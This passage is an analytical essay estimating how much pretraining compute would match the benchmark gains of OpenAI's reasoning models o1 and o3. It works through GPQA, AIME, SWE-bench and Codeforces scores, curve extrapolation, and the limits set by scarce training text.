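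The choice of baseline changes the result considerably. GPT-4.1 scores about 66% on GPQA Diamond, while o3 scores 83.3%. With a slope of 1.26, o3's CEG is 18 relative to GPT-4o but only 5.6 relative to GPT-4.1. If o3 started from GPT-4.1, most of the difference between those two numbers came from whatever made GPT-4.1 better than GPT-4o, not from reasoning training.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho also raises the possibility that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. If so, some of o3's ability came from GPT-4.5's pretraining, and the compute for o3's own training run doesn't include that pretraining.

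The Claude comparison has the same weakness. It assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. The main evidence for this is that Anthropic described the newer model, with extended thinking turned off, as an upgraded version of the older one, but an upgrade could include a lot besides reasoning training.

Ho and Berg could not use other developers' models. They lacked enough data points to fit a good curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, and had no compute estimates for Gemini. The Llama family had no clear reasoning model. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, has a known base, V3, but DeepSeek had partly distilled V3 from an earlier version of R1, so V3 already had some of the benefit of reasoning training.

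### Does the method give too low an answer?

Ho and Berg call their methodology "quite suspicious" in several respects and their estimates highly uncertain, though they still see fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement. The most basic problem is that there are few GPT models to fit, and OpenAI has published training compute for hardly any recent ones. Epoch AI classifies the 10x figure as a "lines on a graph" estimate, a type of analysis that often relies on a handful of data points. When researchers used this type of analysis to measure the rate of progress in AI software, one result was 30,000x a year.

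Contamination, where a model saw some of the test questions during training, could also bias the CEG in either direction. If o1 had seen more of the questions than GPT-4o had, its gain would look too large. If the newer GPT models on the curve had seen more of them than the older ones, the slope would be too steep and o1's CEG too small.

Improvements in pretraining have a more predictable effect, and Ho and Berg warn that ignoring them risks an underestimate. OpenAI made each GPT model larger than the last and also improved the data and training methods, which accounts for part of each rise in score. On a curve that plots score against compute alone, the whole rise appears to come from compute, so the slope is too steep. A GPT-4o scaled up with its own data and methods would improve more slowly than the curve implies and need more compute to match o1. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025),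 which uses CEGs to compare changes in network design, has a similar limitation, because its estimates can't correct for differences in training data, partly because developers often don't publish the details.

A rough calculation shows how large this bias might be. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Training compute for the largest models grew about fivefold a year. In orders of magnitude, that is 0.45 a year from better methods and data and 0.70 from larger runs. If the same rates held for GPT models on GPQA, compute alone would account for only 0.70/1.15, or 61%, of the fitted slope, and Ho and Berg's 9x would become about 37x. The halving time has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months, which gives a range of 20x to nearly 90x. It was also measured on text prediction, and progress on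 science questions may have been faster or slower.

GPT-4o's own position relative to the curve could bias the result in the other direction, because Ho and Berg read C′ off the curve but divide it by GPT-4o's estimated compute. If GPT-4o, as one of the newer models, scored as well as a typical GPT model with twice its compute, a factor of 2 in the 9x would be GPT-4o's own lead over the curve, and o1's gain over GPT-4o would be only 4.5x. This is hard to check because Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute from benchmark scores, which places GPT-4o close to other models with similar scores, however much compute OpenAI really used.

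## How much did a real pretraining scale-up buy on the same tests?

On 27 February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. OpenAI had scaled up pretraining but given the model no reasoning training, and like GPT-4o, it starts its answer immediately. That makes it the closest thing to an experiment on how additional pretraining affects scores on the tests where o1 and o3 did so well. The table compares the GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 scores from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) with the scores of o1 and the released o3.

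| Test | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4.5 (%) | o1 (%) | o3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 53.6 | 71.4 | 77.3 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 36.7 | 74.4 | 92 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7 | 38.0 | 48.9 (later version) | 69.1 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all three tests, and its AIME score was nearly four times as high. But even o1-preview did better than GPT-4.5 on all three, with 73.3%, 44.6% and 41.3%. If scores rise with pretraining compute, a purely pretrained model would need more compute than GPT-4.5 had to match o1. This gives a lower limit on the multiplier without any curve fitting, provided GPT-4.5's compute can be estimated.

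### How much more compute was it?

OpenAI hasn't published a compute figure for GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025) describes the model as "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". Efficiency normally means getting more out of each operation, so this doesn't establish that the training run was ten times as large. The comparison is also with GPT-4, not GPT-4o.

The best evidence is about hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format usually used for training, and large runs typically achieve something like 40% of that. The total is then

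training compute = chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × seconds

The low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ends give 5.7 × 10²⁶, with a geometric midpoint of 2.7 × 10²⁶. GPT-4o's training compute is estimated at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this is 3.3 to 15 times as much, with a midpoint of 7.

Cost estimates give the same range. Epoch AI uses about $200 million as an illustrative cost of pretraining GPT-4.5, and in a footnote expects the training cost to be slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. At $2 per chip-hour and the same 40% utilization, $200 million would buy 3.8 times GPT-4o's compute and $500 million would buy 9.5 times.

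Including Epoch AI's wide range for GPT-4o's own compute widens the range of possible ratios further, to between 2.5 and 57. Either extreme would require several estimates to be wrong in the same direction.

Epoch AI's list of large models gives a much smaller ratio, with GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 1.7 times GPT-4o. But Epoch inferred both numbers from benchmark scores with a curve relating scores to compute, so using them here to measure that relationship would be circular.

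A ratio of 10 is therefore a convenient round number, somewhat on the high side, and 5 is somewhat on the low side.

### The two-point calculation

Using the compute ratio between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, we can draw a line through their scores on the log-odds scale and extend it to the scores of o1 and o3. The resulting compute multiples are our own calculations, not published estimates.

On GPQA, GPT-4o's 53.6% is 0.144 in log-odds and GPT-4.5's 71.4% is 0.915, a gain of 0.771. o1's 77.3% is 1.225, which is 1.081 above GPT-4o. If GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4o's compute, the slope is 0.771 per tenfold increase, and

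CEG = 10^(1.081 / 0.771) = 10^1.40 ≈ 25

For any other compute ratio R, the same formula becomes

CEG = R^(o1's gain / GPT-4.5's gain)

The exponent is the number of GPT-4.5-sized steps it would take to get from GPT-4o to o1, and it doesn't depend on any compute estimate. It is 1.40 on GPQA, and the table shows it for all three tests.

| Target | GPT-4.5-sized steps | Multiple if R = 10 | Multiple if R = 5 |
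|---|---|---|---|
| o1 on GPQA (77.3%) | 1.40 | 25 | 9.6 |
| o3 on GPQA (83.3%) | 1.90 | 80 | 21 |
| o1 on AIME 2024 (74.4%) | 1.93 | 85 | 22 |
| o3 on AIME 2024 (92%) | 2.72 | about 500 | 80 |
| o1 on SWE-bench (48.9%) | 2.37 | about 240 | 46 |
| o3 on SWE-bench (69.1%) | 4.99 | about 100,000 | about 3,100 |

For o1 on GPQA, the midpoint ratio of 7 gives a multiple of 15, and the range of ratios from 3.3 to 15 gives multiples from 5 to 45. Ho and Berg's estimate of 9x is near the low end of those multiples. The two estimates share very little except the S-curve, so their agreement to within a factor of two or three is mildly reassuring.

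The GPQA result also changes little with a different baseline. Using the o1 announcement's 50.6% for GPT-4o instead of 53.6% only lowers the multiple from 25 to 22, because a lower baseline increases both models' gains.

The AIME estimate is less stable. GPT-4.5's 36.7% corresponds to 11 problems out of 30. If it had solved 10, o1's multiple with R = 10 would be about 130 instead of 85, and if it had solved 12, about 60. Using OpenAI's later AIME score for GPT-4o, 13.1%, nearly doubles the multiple to about 160. Roughly the same performance is therefore compatible with any multiple from 60 to 160, even before accounting for uncertainty about the compute.

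### Why SWE-bench gives such enormous numbers

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by only 7.3 points on SWE-bench, or 0.325 in log-odds. That log-odds gain is less than half as large as the one on GPQA and less than a fifth as large as the one on AIME. Because the formula divides by this gain, such a small value converts any decent improvement into an enormous amount of compute.

It also means that small changes in the inputs change the multiples greatly. In April 2025, OpenAI listed GPT-4o at 33.2% instead of 30.7%. With that baseline and R = 10, o1's multiple rises from 240 to 1,300, and o3's from 100,000 to 15 million. The GPT-4.5 system card gives the model's lead over GPT-4o as 2 to 7 points, and a lead of 2 points would make the multiples even larger and less plausible. The o1 system card's score of 40.9%, for an earlier version of o1, lowers o1's multiple to 24.

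Scores also depend on the scaffold. When it released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, OpenAI (2025) reported that it solved 39% of the tasks with Agentless and 61% with an internal set of tools. On the line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a gain that large would take about 570 times the pretraining compute, but here it required no retraining. The GPT-4.5 announcement labels its coding scores "best internal performance" and lists o3-mini at 61.0%, the figure with internal tools, whereas OpenAI's tests in the o1 system card used Agentless. The 100,000-fold figure for o3 therefore compares models that used different scaffolds, and it extrapolates across five steps the size of the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, when OpenAI has taken only one.

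Results on another programming test, SWE-Lancer, suggest that pretraining helps with practical software work more than the SWE-bench scores imply. According to the same announcement, GPT-4.5 earned $186,125 on this benchmark of freelance jobs, compared with $138,750 for GPT-4o. It also earned about twice as much as the reasoning model o3-mini, which made $89,625 at high effort.

I would not use the SWE-bench multiples for anything except showing how the method fails.

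### GPT-4.5 was more than a bigger GPT-4o

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of more pretraining, because OpenAI changed other things too. Its announcement attributes GPT-4.5's gains to "purely scaling up unsupervised learning", OpenAI's term for pretraining, but the same page credits more compute and data "along with architecture and optimization innovations". OpenAI also changed post-training, adding new supervision methods to those it had used for GPT-4o and developing new techniques for training large models on data derived from smaller ones.

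As with Ho and Berg's curve, any gain from these changes makes the slope too steep and the multiples too low. OpenAI doesn't say which smaller models produced the data. If they included reasoning models, GPT-4.5 may have gained a little of the benefit of reasoning training, which it is supposed to lack.

o1's multiple could instead be too large if OpenAI got less out of GPT-4.5 than it could have. OpenAI had been updating GPT-4o for months, while it released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview", and the model was expensive to run and therefore to experiment on. Better post-training might have raised GPT-4.5's scores, which would have made the line steeper and o1's multiple smaller.

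Post-training barely changed the original GPT-4's average score on a collection of multiple-choice exams. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 73.7% for the pretrained model and 74.0% for the post-trained model. The same may not hold for later models on GPQA, because the exams were mostly easier and developers have put far more effort into post-training since.

The same report describes a cleaner experiment. OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same methods as GPT-4, fitted a curve to their results on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and used it to predict GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of the problems. The prediction was accurate, even though the small models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Testing a similar series for GPT-4o on GPQA and AIME would remove most of the uncertainty about the slope, though perhaps not for AIME, where small models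 would score close to zero. OpenAI may well have such a series, but it hasn't published it.

Two scores also aren't enough to tell whether the trend is straight, because a line fits any two points exactly. A moderate bend wouldn't matter much for o1 on GPQA, where the line extends less than half a step beyond GPT-4.5, but it would matter more for o3 on AIME, where the extension is nearly two steps.

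### Codeforces has no pretraining curve

OpenAI's table has no Codeforces rating for GPT-4.5, so this comparison uses the previous step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The GPT-4 report rates GPT-3.5 at 260 and GPT-4 at 392, both below the 5th percentile of human competitors.

To calculate those ratings, OpenAI took 10 recent contests with about six problems each, gave the model ten attempts per problem, and simulated each contest 100 times. For each simulation, it repeatedly updated the model's rating, as if the model kept performing the same way, until the rating stopped changing, and then it averaged the results. The model solved nothing in roughly half of the simulations, and each of those counted as a rating of 0. GPT-3.5 reached about 1000 in its best contest and GPT-4 about 1300, so the averages mostly reflect how often each model got a zero.

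OpenAI didn't use this procedure for GPT-4o and o1, so GPT-4o's 808 and GPT-4's 392 are on different scales, and the 416-point difference between them doesn't measure progress.

Ignoring all this produces an absurd estimate. GPT-4 scored 132 points higher than GPT-3.5. OpenAI never disclosed GPT-3.5's training compute, but if it was close to GPT-3's, GPT-4 used about 68 times as much, which works out to 72 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, o1's 865-point lead over GPT-4o would take twelve tenfold increases, or a trillion times as much compute.

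A later benchmark does rate GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in the same way. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, collected 584 problems from Codeforces and other major contests and calculated ratings by comparing the models with human participants:

| Model | Rating | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 592 | 1,133 |
| GPT-4.5 | 881 | 968 |
| GPT-4.1 | 889 | 2,131 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1006 | 2,662 |
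| o3-mini | 1777 | 18,230 |

GPT-4.5 scored 289 points higher than GPT-4o on Codeforces, a gain that looks usable for extrapolation. At that rate, o3-mini would be 4.1 steps of that size above GPT-4o, or about 13,000 times the compute if each step takes 10 times as much (R = 10). OpenAI reports that o3-mini at medium effort matches o1 on Codeforces, so this figure could also serve as an estimate for o1.

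But GPT-4.1 mini, a much smaller model without reasoning training, outscored both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. It gained 414 points over GPT-4o, so something other than pretraining compute is raising these ratings, perhaps better training data for code or the longer answers. That could also explain some or all of GPT-4.5's 289-point gain. The non-reasoning models were also near the bottom of what the benchmark can measure. GPT-4o solved 9.9% of the easy problems and GPT-4.5 solved 26.8%, and neither solved any medium or hard ones.

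Neither set of ratings supports a defensible estimate of how much ratings rise with pretraining compute. They give only a lower limit on the scale-up needed to match o3-mini. GPT-4.5 is rated nearly 900 points below o3-mini, so a scale-up of its size was far from enough.

### Did GPT-4.5 fall short?

Many people thought GPT-4.5 was a disappointment, and some concluded that scaling up pretraining was no longer worthwhile. If each further tenfold increase in pretraining compute improves scores less than the last, extending the line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 overestimates the scores of even larger models, and all the multiples in the table are too low.

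The case for weakening returns rests partly on OpenAI's hopes for GPT-4.5. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that the model, known internally as Orion, was originally meant to be GPT-5 but never showed the across-the-board jump in performance that the name would have required. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter essay, is partly an apology from a writer who had expected this round of scaling to have obvious effects. Awkwardly for OpenAI, the table that introduced GPT-4.5 also showed o3-mini, a far cheaper model, scoring 79.7% on GPQA and 87.3% on AIME.

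The opposing case is that people expected too much from the added compute. GPT-4.5 probably used about 13 times as much as the original GPT-4 (2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP against 2.1 × 10²⁵). On a log scale, that is a little over half of the hundredfold increase that used to separate GPT generations, so the name "4.5" was about right. By 2025, people were mostly comparing it with o1 and with GPT-4o, which had two years of other improvements over the original GPT-4.

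*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, an essay on Substack, uses Meta's Llama 3 family to test whether returns to pretraining have collapsed. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so they differ mainly in compute. The essay fits a line to their benchmark scores and extends it to GPT-4.5, which it assumes had ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5's scores are on or above the line. This is decent evidence against a collapse in returns, but it can't rule out a modest decline. OpenAI's data and methods may have been better than Meta's, which would raise GPT-4.5's scores and hide some of the decline.

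The GPQA slopes from the previous section can be used to predict GPT-4.5's score, starting from GPT-4o's 53.6% and using seven times the compute. Denain's slope of 0.49, which comes from many developers' models, predicts 64%. The slope of 1.26 implied by Ho and Berg's estimate for the GPT family predicts 77%, practically the same as o1's score. GPT-4.5 scored 71.4%, between the two predictions, so both sides can cite it as evidence. The GPT trend is an unfair standard for a single scale-up, though, because it also reflects years of better data and methods. I lean towards thinking that GPT-4.5 delivered roughly what its compute implied on GPQA. It is easier to argue that it fell short on SWE-bench.

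OpenAI's later choices, including its announcement within two months that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from developers, don't establish whether the gains from pretraining had slowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in larger pretraining runs to economics: companies had to divide limited computing resources between pretraining, post-training and running their models, and pretraining offered the lowest return of the three. Epoch AI likewise argues that OpenAI turned to post-training because it had better returns at the margin. Pretraining could have kept improving models at the same rate and still lost out to a method that achieved more for less money.

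## What can a multiplier mean when no pretrained model has reached the score?

GPT-4.5 is the largest known step in pretraining beyond GPT-4o, and it scored below o1 on GPQA, AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Any multiplier for o1 therefore describes a training run that nobody has carried out. How much this matters depends on how far past GPT-4.5 we have to extrapolate and on how the multiplier will be used.

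### Between two models and beyond them

GPT-4o scored 53.6% on GPQA and GPT-4.5 scored 71.4%, so the compute a GPT model needs to score 65% lies between the amounts used to train those two, and any sensible curve through both points gives nearly the same estimate. Estimating the compute needed to match o1 or o3 means extending the curve past GPT-4.5, where there are no scores from pretrained models to constrain it.

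The table shows how the multiplier changes with the choice of curve. Each curve passes exactly through the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, on the assumption that GPT-4.5 took ten times as much compute as GPT-4o. The entries are multiples of GPT-4o's compute.

| Curve | 65% | 77.3% (o1) | 83.3% (o3) | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve from 0% to 100% | 4.1 | 25 | 80 | 460 |
| S-curve from 25% (guessing) to 100% | 4.3 | 23 | 62 | 270 |
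| Errors shrink by the same fraction with each tenfold increase | 3.8 | 30 | 130 | 1,500 |
| S-curve that levels off at 92% | 4.0 | 29 | 130 | 6,600 |
| S-curve that levels off at 88% | 3.9 | 32 | 250 | none |

At a score of 65%, the multipliers from the different curves agree to within about 15%. For o1 they range from 23 to 32, a smaller spread than the uncertainty about GPT-4.5's compute. For o3 they differ by a factor of four. At a score of 90%, they range from 270 to 6,600, and a curve that levels off at 90.5% would give about 125,000. If the curve levels off at 88%, the CEG doesn't exist, because no amount of compute reaches 90%.

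Testing smaller models would not show which ceiling is right. A model with a tenth of GPT-4o's compute would score 35% on the first curve, 33% on the curve that levels off at 92% and 32% on the one that levels off at 88%. With 198 questions, the standard error at these scores is about 3 points, roughly the difference between the highest and the lowest.

The scores of later reasoning models don't show how high a model without reasoning training could score either. The o3 preview's 87.7% on GPQA proves that the answer key allows at least that much, but models without reasoning training could have a lower ceiling if some questions need more careful working than they can manage at any size.

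Scores also become too coarse near 100%. On AIME, with the slope implied by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, solving one more problem multiplies the CEG by 1.2 when the score goes from 15 to 16 out of 30, but by 2.6 when it goes from 28 to 29. Solving all 30 makes the CEG infinite, because a perfect score has infinite log-odds.

### Not enough text

Ho and Berg concede in a footnote that when a CEG is very large, the run it implies could be "a purely fictional hypothetical". They write that there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's. A developer could generate synthetic text, but they expect that this would change how scores rise with compute, so the old curve would no longer apply.

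Grok 4 took about 13 times as much compute as GPT-4o, so the concession doesn't affect the estimate of 9x for o1 on GPQA, and it barely affects a multiple of 25x. It does affect multiples in the thousands.

A scaling law gives a rough idea of where the trouble starts. The 2022 "Chinchilla" law, whose constants Gundlach and colleagues reproduce, predicts the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

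loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

If a developer runs out of text, D stays fixed and extra compute can only go into a larger N. The middle term shrinks towards zero while the last term stays the same. GPT-4o's token count is unknown, so this estimate uses Llama 3.1-405B's 15.6 trillion. With that much text, even an infinitely large network would only match the loss of a run with 15 times GPT-4o's compute and no limit on text. Ten times as much text would raise the limit to about 1,000 times GPT-4o's compute. Raising it to 100,000 times, the multiple that the GPT-4.5 comparison gave for o3 on SWE-bench, would require about 2,000 trillion tokens.

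These figures extrapolate the law far beyond the models it was fitted to, and they don't account for methods such as training on the same text several times. Still, they suggest that the shortage of text starts to matter at multiples in the tens or hundreds, well below the largest published multiples.

OpenAI had this problem in mind when it developed o1. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown recalls that colleagues expected to hit a "data wall" before they ran short of compute, and were looking for a method that would get more out of the data they had.

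### What people use the number for

A multiplier can be a forecast that GPT-4o would score as well as o1 if it were trained again with that many times more compute. That forecast is reasonable for o1 on GPQA. At $2 per chip-hour, the price used earlier for GPT-4.5, a run 25 times the size of GPT-4o's would cost about $1.3 billion, and a company could pay that to test the forecast. By the same arithmetic, the run implied by o3's SWE-bench score would cost over $5 trillion, and the company would also need to find enough text to train on.

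The multiplier can also be a minimum. GPT-4.5 used 3 to 15 times GPT-4o's compute and still fell short of o1, so matching o1 takes more than that. This conclusion is wrong only if OpenAI developed GPT-4.5 so poorly that a well-made model of the same size would have matched o1. That is conceivable on GPQA, where GPT-4.5 trails o1 by 6 points, but hard to believe on AIME, where it trails by 38.

Ho and Berg use their estimate partly to rank innovations, placing reasoning training above the Transformer and above mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. An error in the slope doesn't change the ranking on a single test, because it raises every CEG on that test to the same power. But the CEG always rises with the score, so ranking by CEG on one test gives the same order as ranking by score, and converting to compute adds nothing. The conversion is only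 useful for comparing improvements measured on different tests, where errors in the slopes can change the ranking.

The ranking above mixture-of-experts is fairly secure, since Gundlach and colleagues used other researchers' experiments to estimate that gain at about 2x. The ranking above the Transformer is much less certain, for the reasons given earlier. Such gains also can't safely be multiplied together. When Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of improvements separately, the product of the gains was 21.7x, but the same improvements combined gave 7.9x.

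The largest multiples come from remarks that express surprise. In a talk at the University of Tokyo in early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that much smaller models were now reaching results on many benchmarks that OpenAI would once have expected only from GPT-6, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO says merging LLM scaling and reasoning may bring new scientific knowledge*. If each generation uses 100 times the pretraining compute of the last, GPT-6 would use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Lightcap's "GPT-7 or GPT-8" implied at least a million times as much, so the remarks of two senior people at OpenAI differ by a factor of 100 or more.

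Taken literally, Altman's comparison is too generous to o3 on science questions. Extending the standard S-curve to 10,000 times GPT-4o's compute gives a GPQA score of 96%, but o3 scored 83.3%. Altman named no benchmark, and may have been thinking mainly of programming, which he used as his example of fast progress. He also said that the new method "doesn't get better at everything", whereas a GPT-6 made by pretraining presumably would. His comparison is decent evidence that the results far exceeded OpenAI's expectations, but it doesn't help much in estimating the multiple, because OpenAI hasn't published the curve behind those expectations. Brown didn't imply a precise multiple in the podcast, where he said that reasoning is equivalent to scaling up compute "by a ton".

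### Does reasoning training belong on this scale at all?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sorts improvements in language models into five categories. He classes better optimisers and network designs as efficiency improvements, since they let a developer reach the same result with less compute. He places long reasoning at inference time, and the training that makes it possible, among changes "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'", together with image input, tools and training on people's preferences.

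Byrnes agrees that these changes are important. He disputes the claim that training efficiency improves exponentially, including Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. That estimate measures performance by text prediction, which reasoning training doesn't aim to improve, so o1 may have gained nothing over its base model on that measure.

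A commenter on the post objected that reasoning training can be quantified in the same way, because a small model with reasoning training can match a much larger model without it. This amounts to a CEG measured on benchmarks. There is a precedent in the post itself, which quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explaining that a "compute multiplier" of 2 means reaching the same score on a coding task for half the money.

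The same commenter added that reasoning training made possible advanced mathematics and programming that had been far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. This undercuts the commenter's first point, because if larger plain models can't do a task at all, none can match the reasoning model's score and the CEG is undefined. The disagreement is therefore about whether the plain models' curve reaches the score in question. It very probably reaches 77% on GPQA, because GPT-4.5 got within 6 points. Nobody has shown that it reaches o3's Codeforces rating, so Byrnes's label fits better there.

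Gundlach and colleagues take a middle position. They cite the 10x estimate but leave reasoning models out of their accounting, noting that the gain comes with much higher inference costs. They suggest tracking several kinds of progress separately, including capability and the cost of running a model, because training efficiency captures only part of overall progress.

### The gain depends on the starting model

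Even where a CEG exists, it can change with scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, the loss above an irreducible minimum is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for Transformers, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute makes its CEG over the LSTM about 2.4 times as large.

Measured progress therefore depends on the baseline. For the same series of increasingly large Transformers with mixture-of-experts, the efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but stays at 2x when compared with ordinary Transformers.

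The gain from reasoning training probably depends on scale too, though Gundlach and colleagues didn't test this. In his interview with Latent Space, Brown says that reasoning on top of GPT-2 would have gained almost nothing, and compares it to asking a pigeon to think very hard about chess. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, from an online textbook on post-training, likewise reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning became workable only with base models from about 2024 on. If the CEG was close to 1 for GPT-2 and about 10 for GPT-4o, a developer couldn't assume it would be 10 for the next base model. It might be larger for a better model, but it might also look smaller on an easy test, where a better base model would leave little room for improvement.

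### Later models that don't "think"

The cleanest way to replace the extrapolation would be to find a later model that scores as well as o1 without reasoning training. Several models appear to qualify. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models that users can switch between a thinking mode, with a long chain of thought, and a non-thinking mode without one. Alibaba later released an updated 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, that has only the non-thinking mode. The table takes the updated model's scores from *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025), which also reports further training of the original 4-billion-parameter model, and the other scores from Alibaba's report.

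| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 11.1 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | 59.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38.5 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 40.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 25.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 60.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B after further training, non-thinking | 75.1 | 55.9 |
| o1 | 74.3 | 78.0 |

A non-thinking model has matched o1 on AIME, but none has on GPQA, where the best, Llama 4 Maverick, scores 8 points below o1.

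The AIME result cannot serve as a pretraining baseline. The model has 4 billion parameters, so it would have had to train on about 1,600 trillion tokens, 100 times as many as Llama 3.1-405B, to use as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o. It can't have come close. Treating it as a plain pretrained model would therefore imply that matching o1 takes less compute than GPT-4o used, and that reasoning training was equivalent to a reduction in pretraining compute.

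The ability of Alibaba's flagship model in non-thinking mode came from training after pretraining. That training had four stages. Alibaba first trained the model on long worked solutions, then ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then trained it to answer without thinking, and finally ran reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. The non-thinking mode therefore runs on a network that has already had reasoning training.

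Alibaba trained the small models on the outputs of its larger models in both modes, then adjusted them to match the larger models' token probabilities. This took a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage process. With thinking switched on, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 73.8% on AIME 2024, practically the same as o1. Its own training compute doesn't include the teacher's pretraining or reasoning training. (DeepSeek-V3 has a similar problem, because it was partly distilled from a reasoning model.) The score also suggests that the floor Brown describes is a minimum level of ability, not size, and that a small model can reach it with a good enough teacher.

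Some "non-thinking" models now also work through problems at length, but in the answer itself, without a separate thinking section. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 wrote about 7,900 tokens per AIME problem, and the further-trained model wrote about 10,500, compared with 18,000 for the original in thinking mode.

Baseline models with no reasoning-model output in their training data will probably become harder to find. Developers have good reason to train on that output, and even one that tried to avoid it would pick some up from the web. GPT-4.5 may remain the best comparison available, although its training data may include some too.

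### Human standard deviations

The jump can also be expressed without compute, as how far each model moved through the range of human ability. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measures this in standard deviations. It takes a model's percentile among human test-takers, assumes that human ability is normally distributed, and converts the percentile into standard deviations from the average. The 84th percentile is one standard deviation above average, the 98th is two and the 99.9th is three. The essay reports that o1-preview, o1 and o3 are each about one standard deviation better than the model before it on both Codeforces and AIME.

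Checked against OpenAI's Codeforces percentiles, "about one" standard deviation per step is a bit low but the right order of magnitude. GPT-4o was in the 11th percentile (1.2 standard deviations below average), o1 in the 89th (1.2 above) and the o3 checkpoint in the 99.8th (2.9 above). o1-preview's rating of 1258 is near the 63rd percentile (0.3 above), going by the percentiles Alibaba lists for similar ratings. The successive steps from GPT-4o to o1-preview, o1 and o3 are therefore 1.6, 0.9 and 1.7 standard deviations. OpenAI later gave o1 a higher rating of 1891, which changes the last two steps to 1.5 and 1.0.

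On this scale, o1 is about 2.5 standard deviations above GPT-4o at competitive programming, and o3 about 4. Calculating these gaps doesn't require a hypothetical training run or a pretraining curve, so they are especially useful for Codeforces, where there is no defensible curve to extend.

Scales based on human variation have their own weaknesses. Codeforces entrants chose to enter programming contests, so one standard deviation among them is a different amount of skill from one among the general public. Redwood Research calls its own approach messy for a related reason, because it applies figures from exams like the SAT, which a broad population takes, to people within a single profession. The normal curve is also a guess at the extremes, where o3 now scores. And a model can be far better than people at some parts of a job and worse at others, so its position on a human scale may not mean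 what it would for a person.

Converting standard deviations back into compute raises the earlier problems again. The essay estimates a gain of roughly 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, with "huge error bars", and assumes that some of the increase also goes into running more copies at a higher speed. The essay bases this rate partly on the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which it estimates at 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Gains on that step ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT to 1.9 on AP Calculus. The rate is also based on the o-series, where the tenfold increases were in reinforcement learning, not pretraining.

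If performance rises by one standard deviation per tenfold increase in pretraining compute, o1's lead over GPT-4o on Codeforces would correspond to about 280 times the compute. The essay also considers rates of 2 to 4 standard deviations, based on the Go program AlphaGo Zero, and 2 to 6, based on the relation between human brain size and IQ. At a rate of 4, the same lead would correspond to only 4 times the compute.

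## How much of the jump depends on the inference budget?

o1's multiple of about 85 on AIME 2024 comes from its score of 74.4%, with one answer per problem. OpenAI also published two higher scores for the same model on the same exam. Submitting the most common of 64 answers gave 83%. Sampling 1,000 answers and submitting the one that a learned scoring function rated highest gave 93%. The table converts these scores into multiples of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, using the line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. R is the assumed ratio between those two models' compute.

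| Model and budget | AIME 2024 (%) | Multiple if R = 10 | Multiple if R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one answer | 9.3 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o, vote of 64 | 13.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| o1-preview, one answer | 44.6 | 15 | 7 |
| o1-preview, vote of 64 | 56.7 | 30 | 11 |
| o1, one answer | 74.4 | 85 | 22 |
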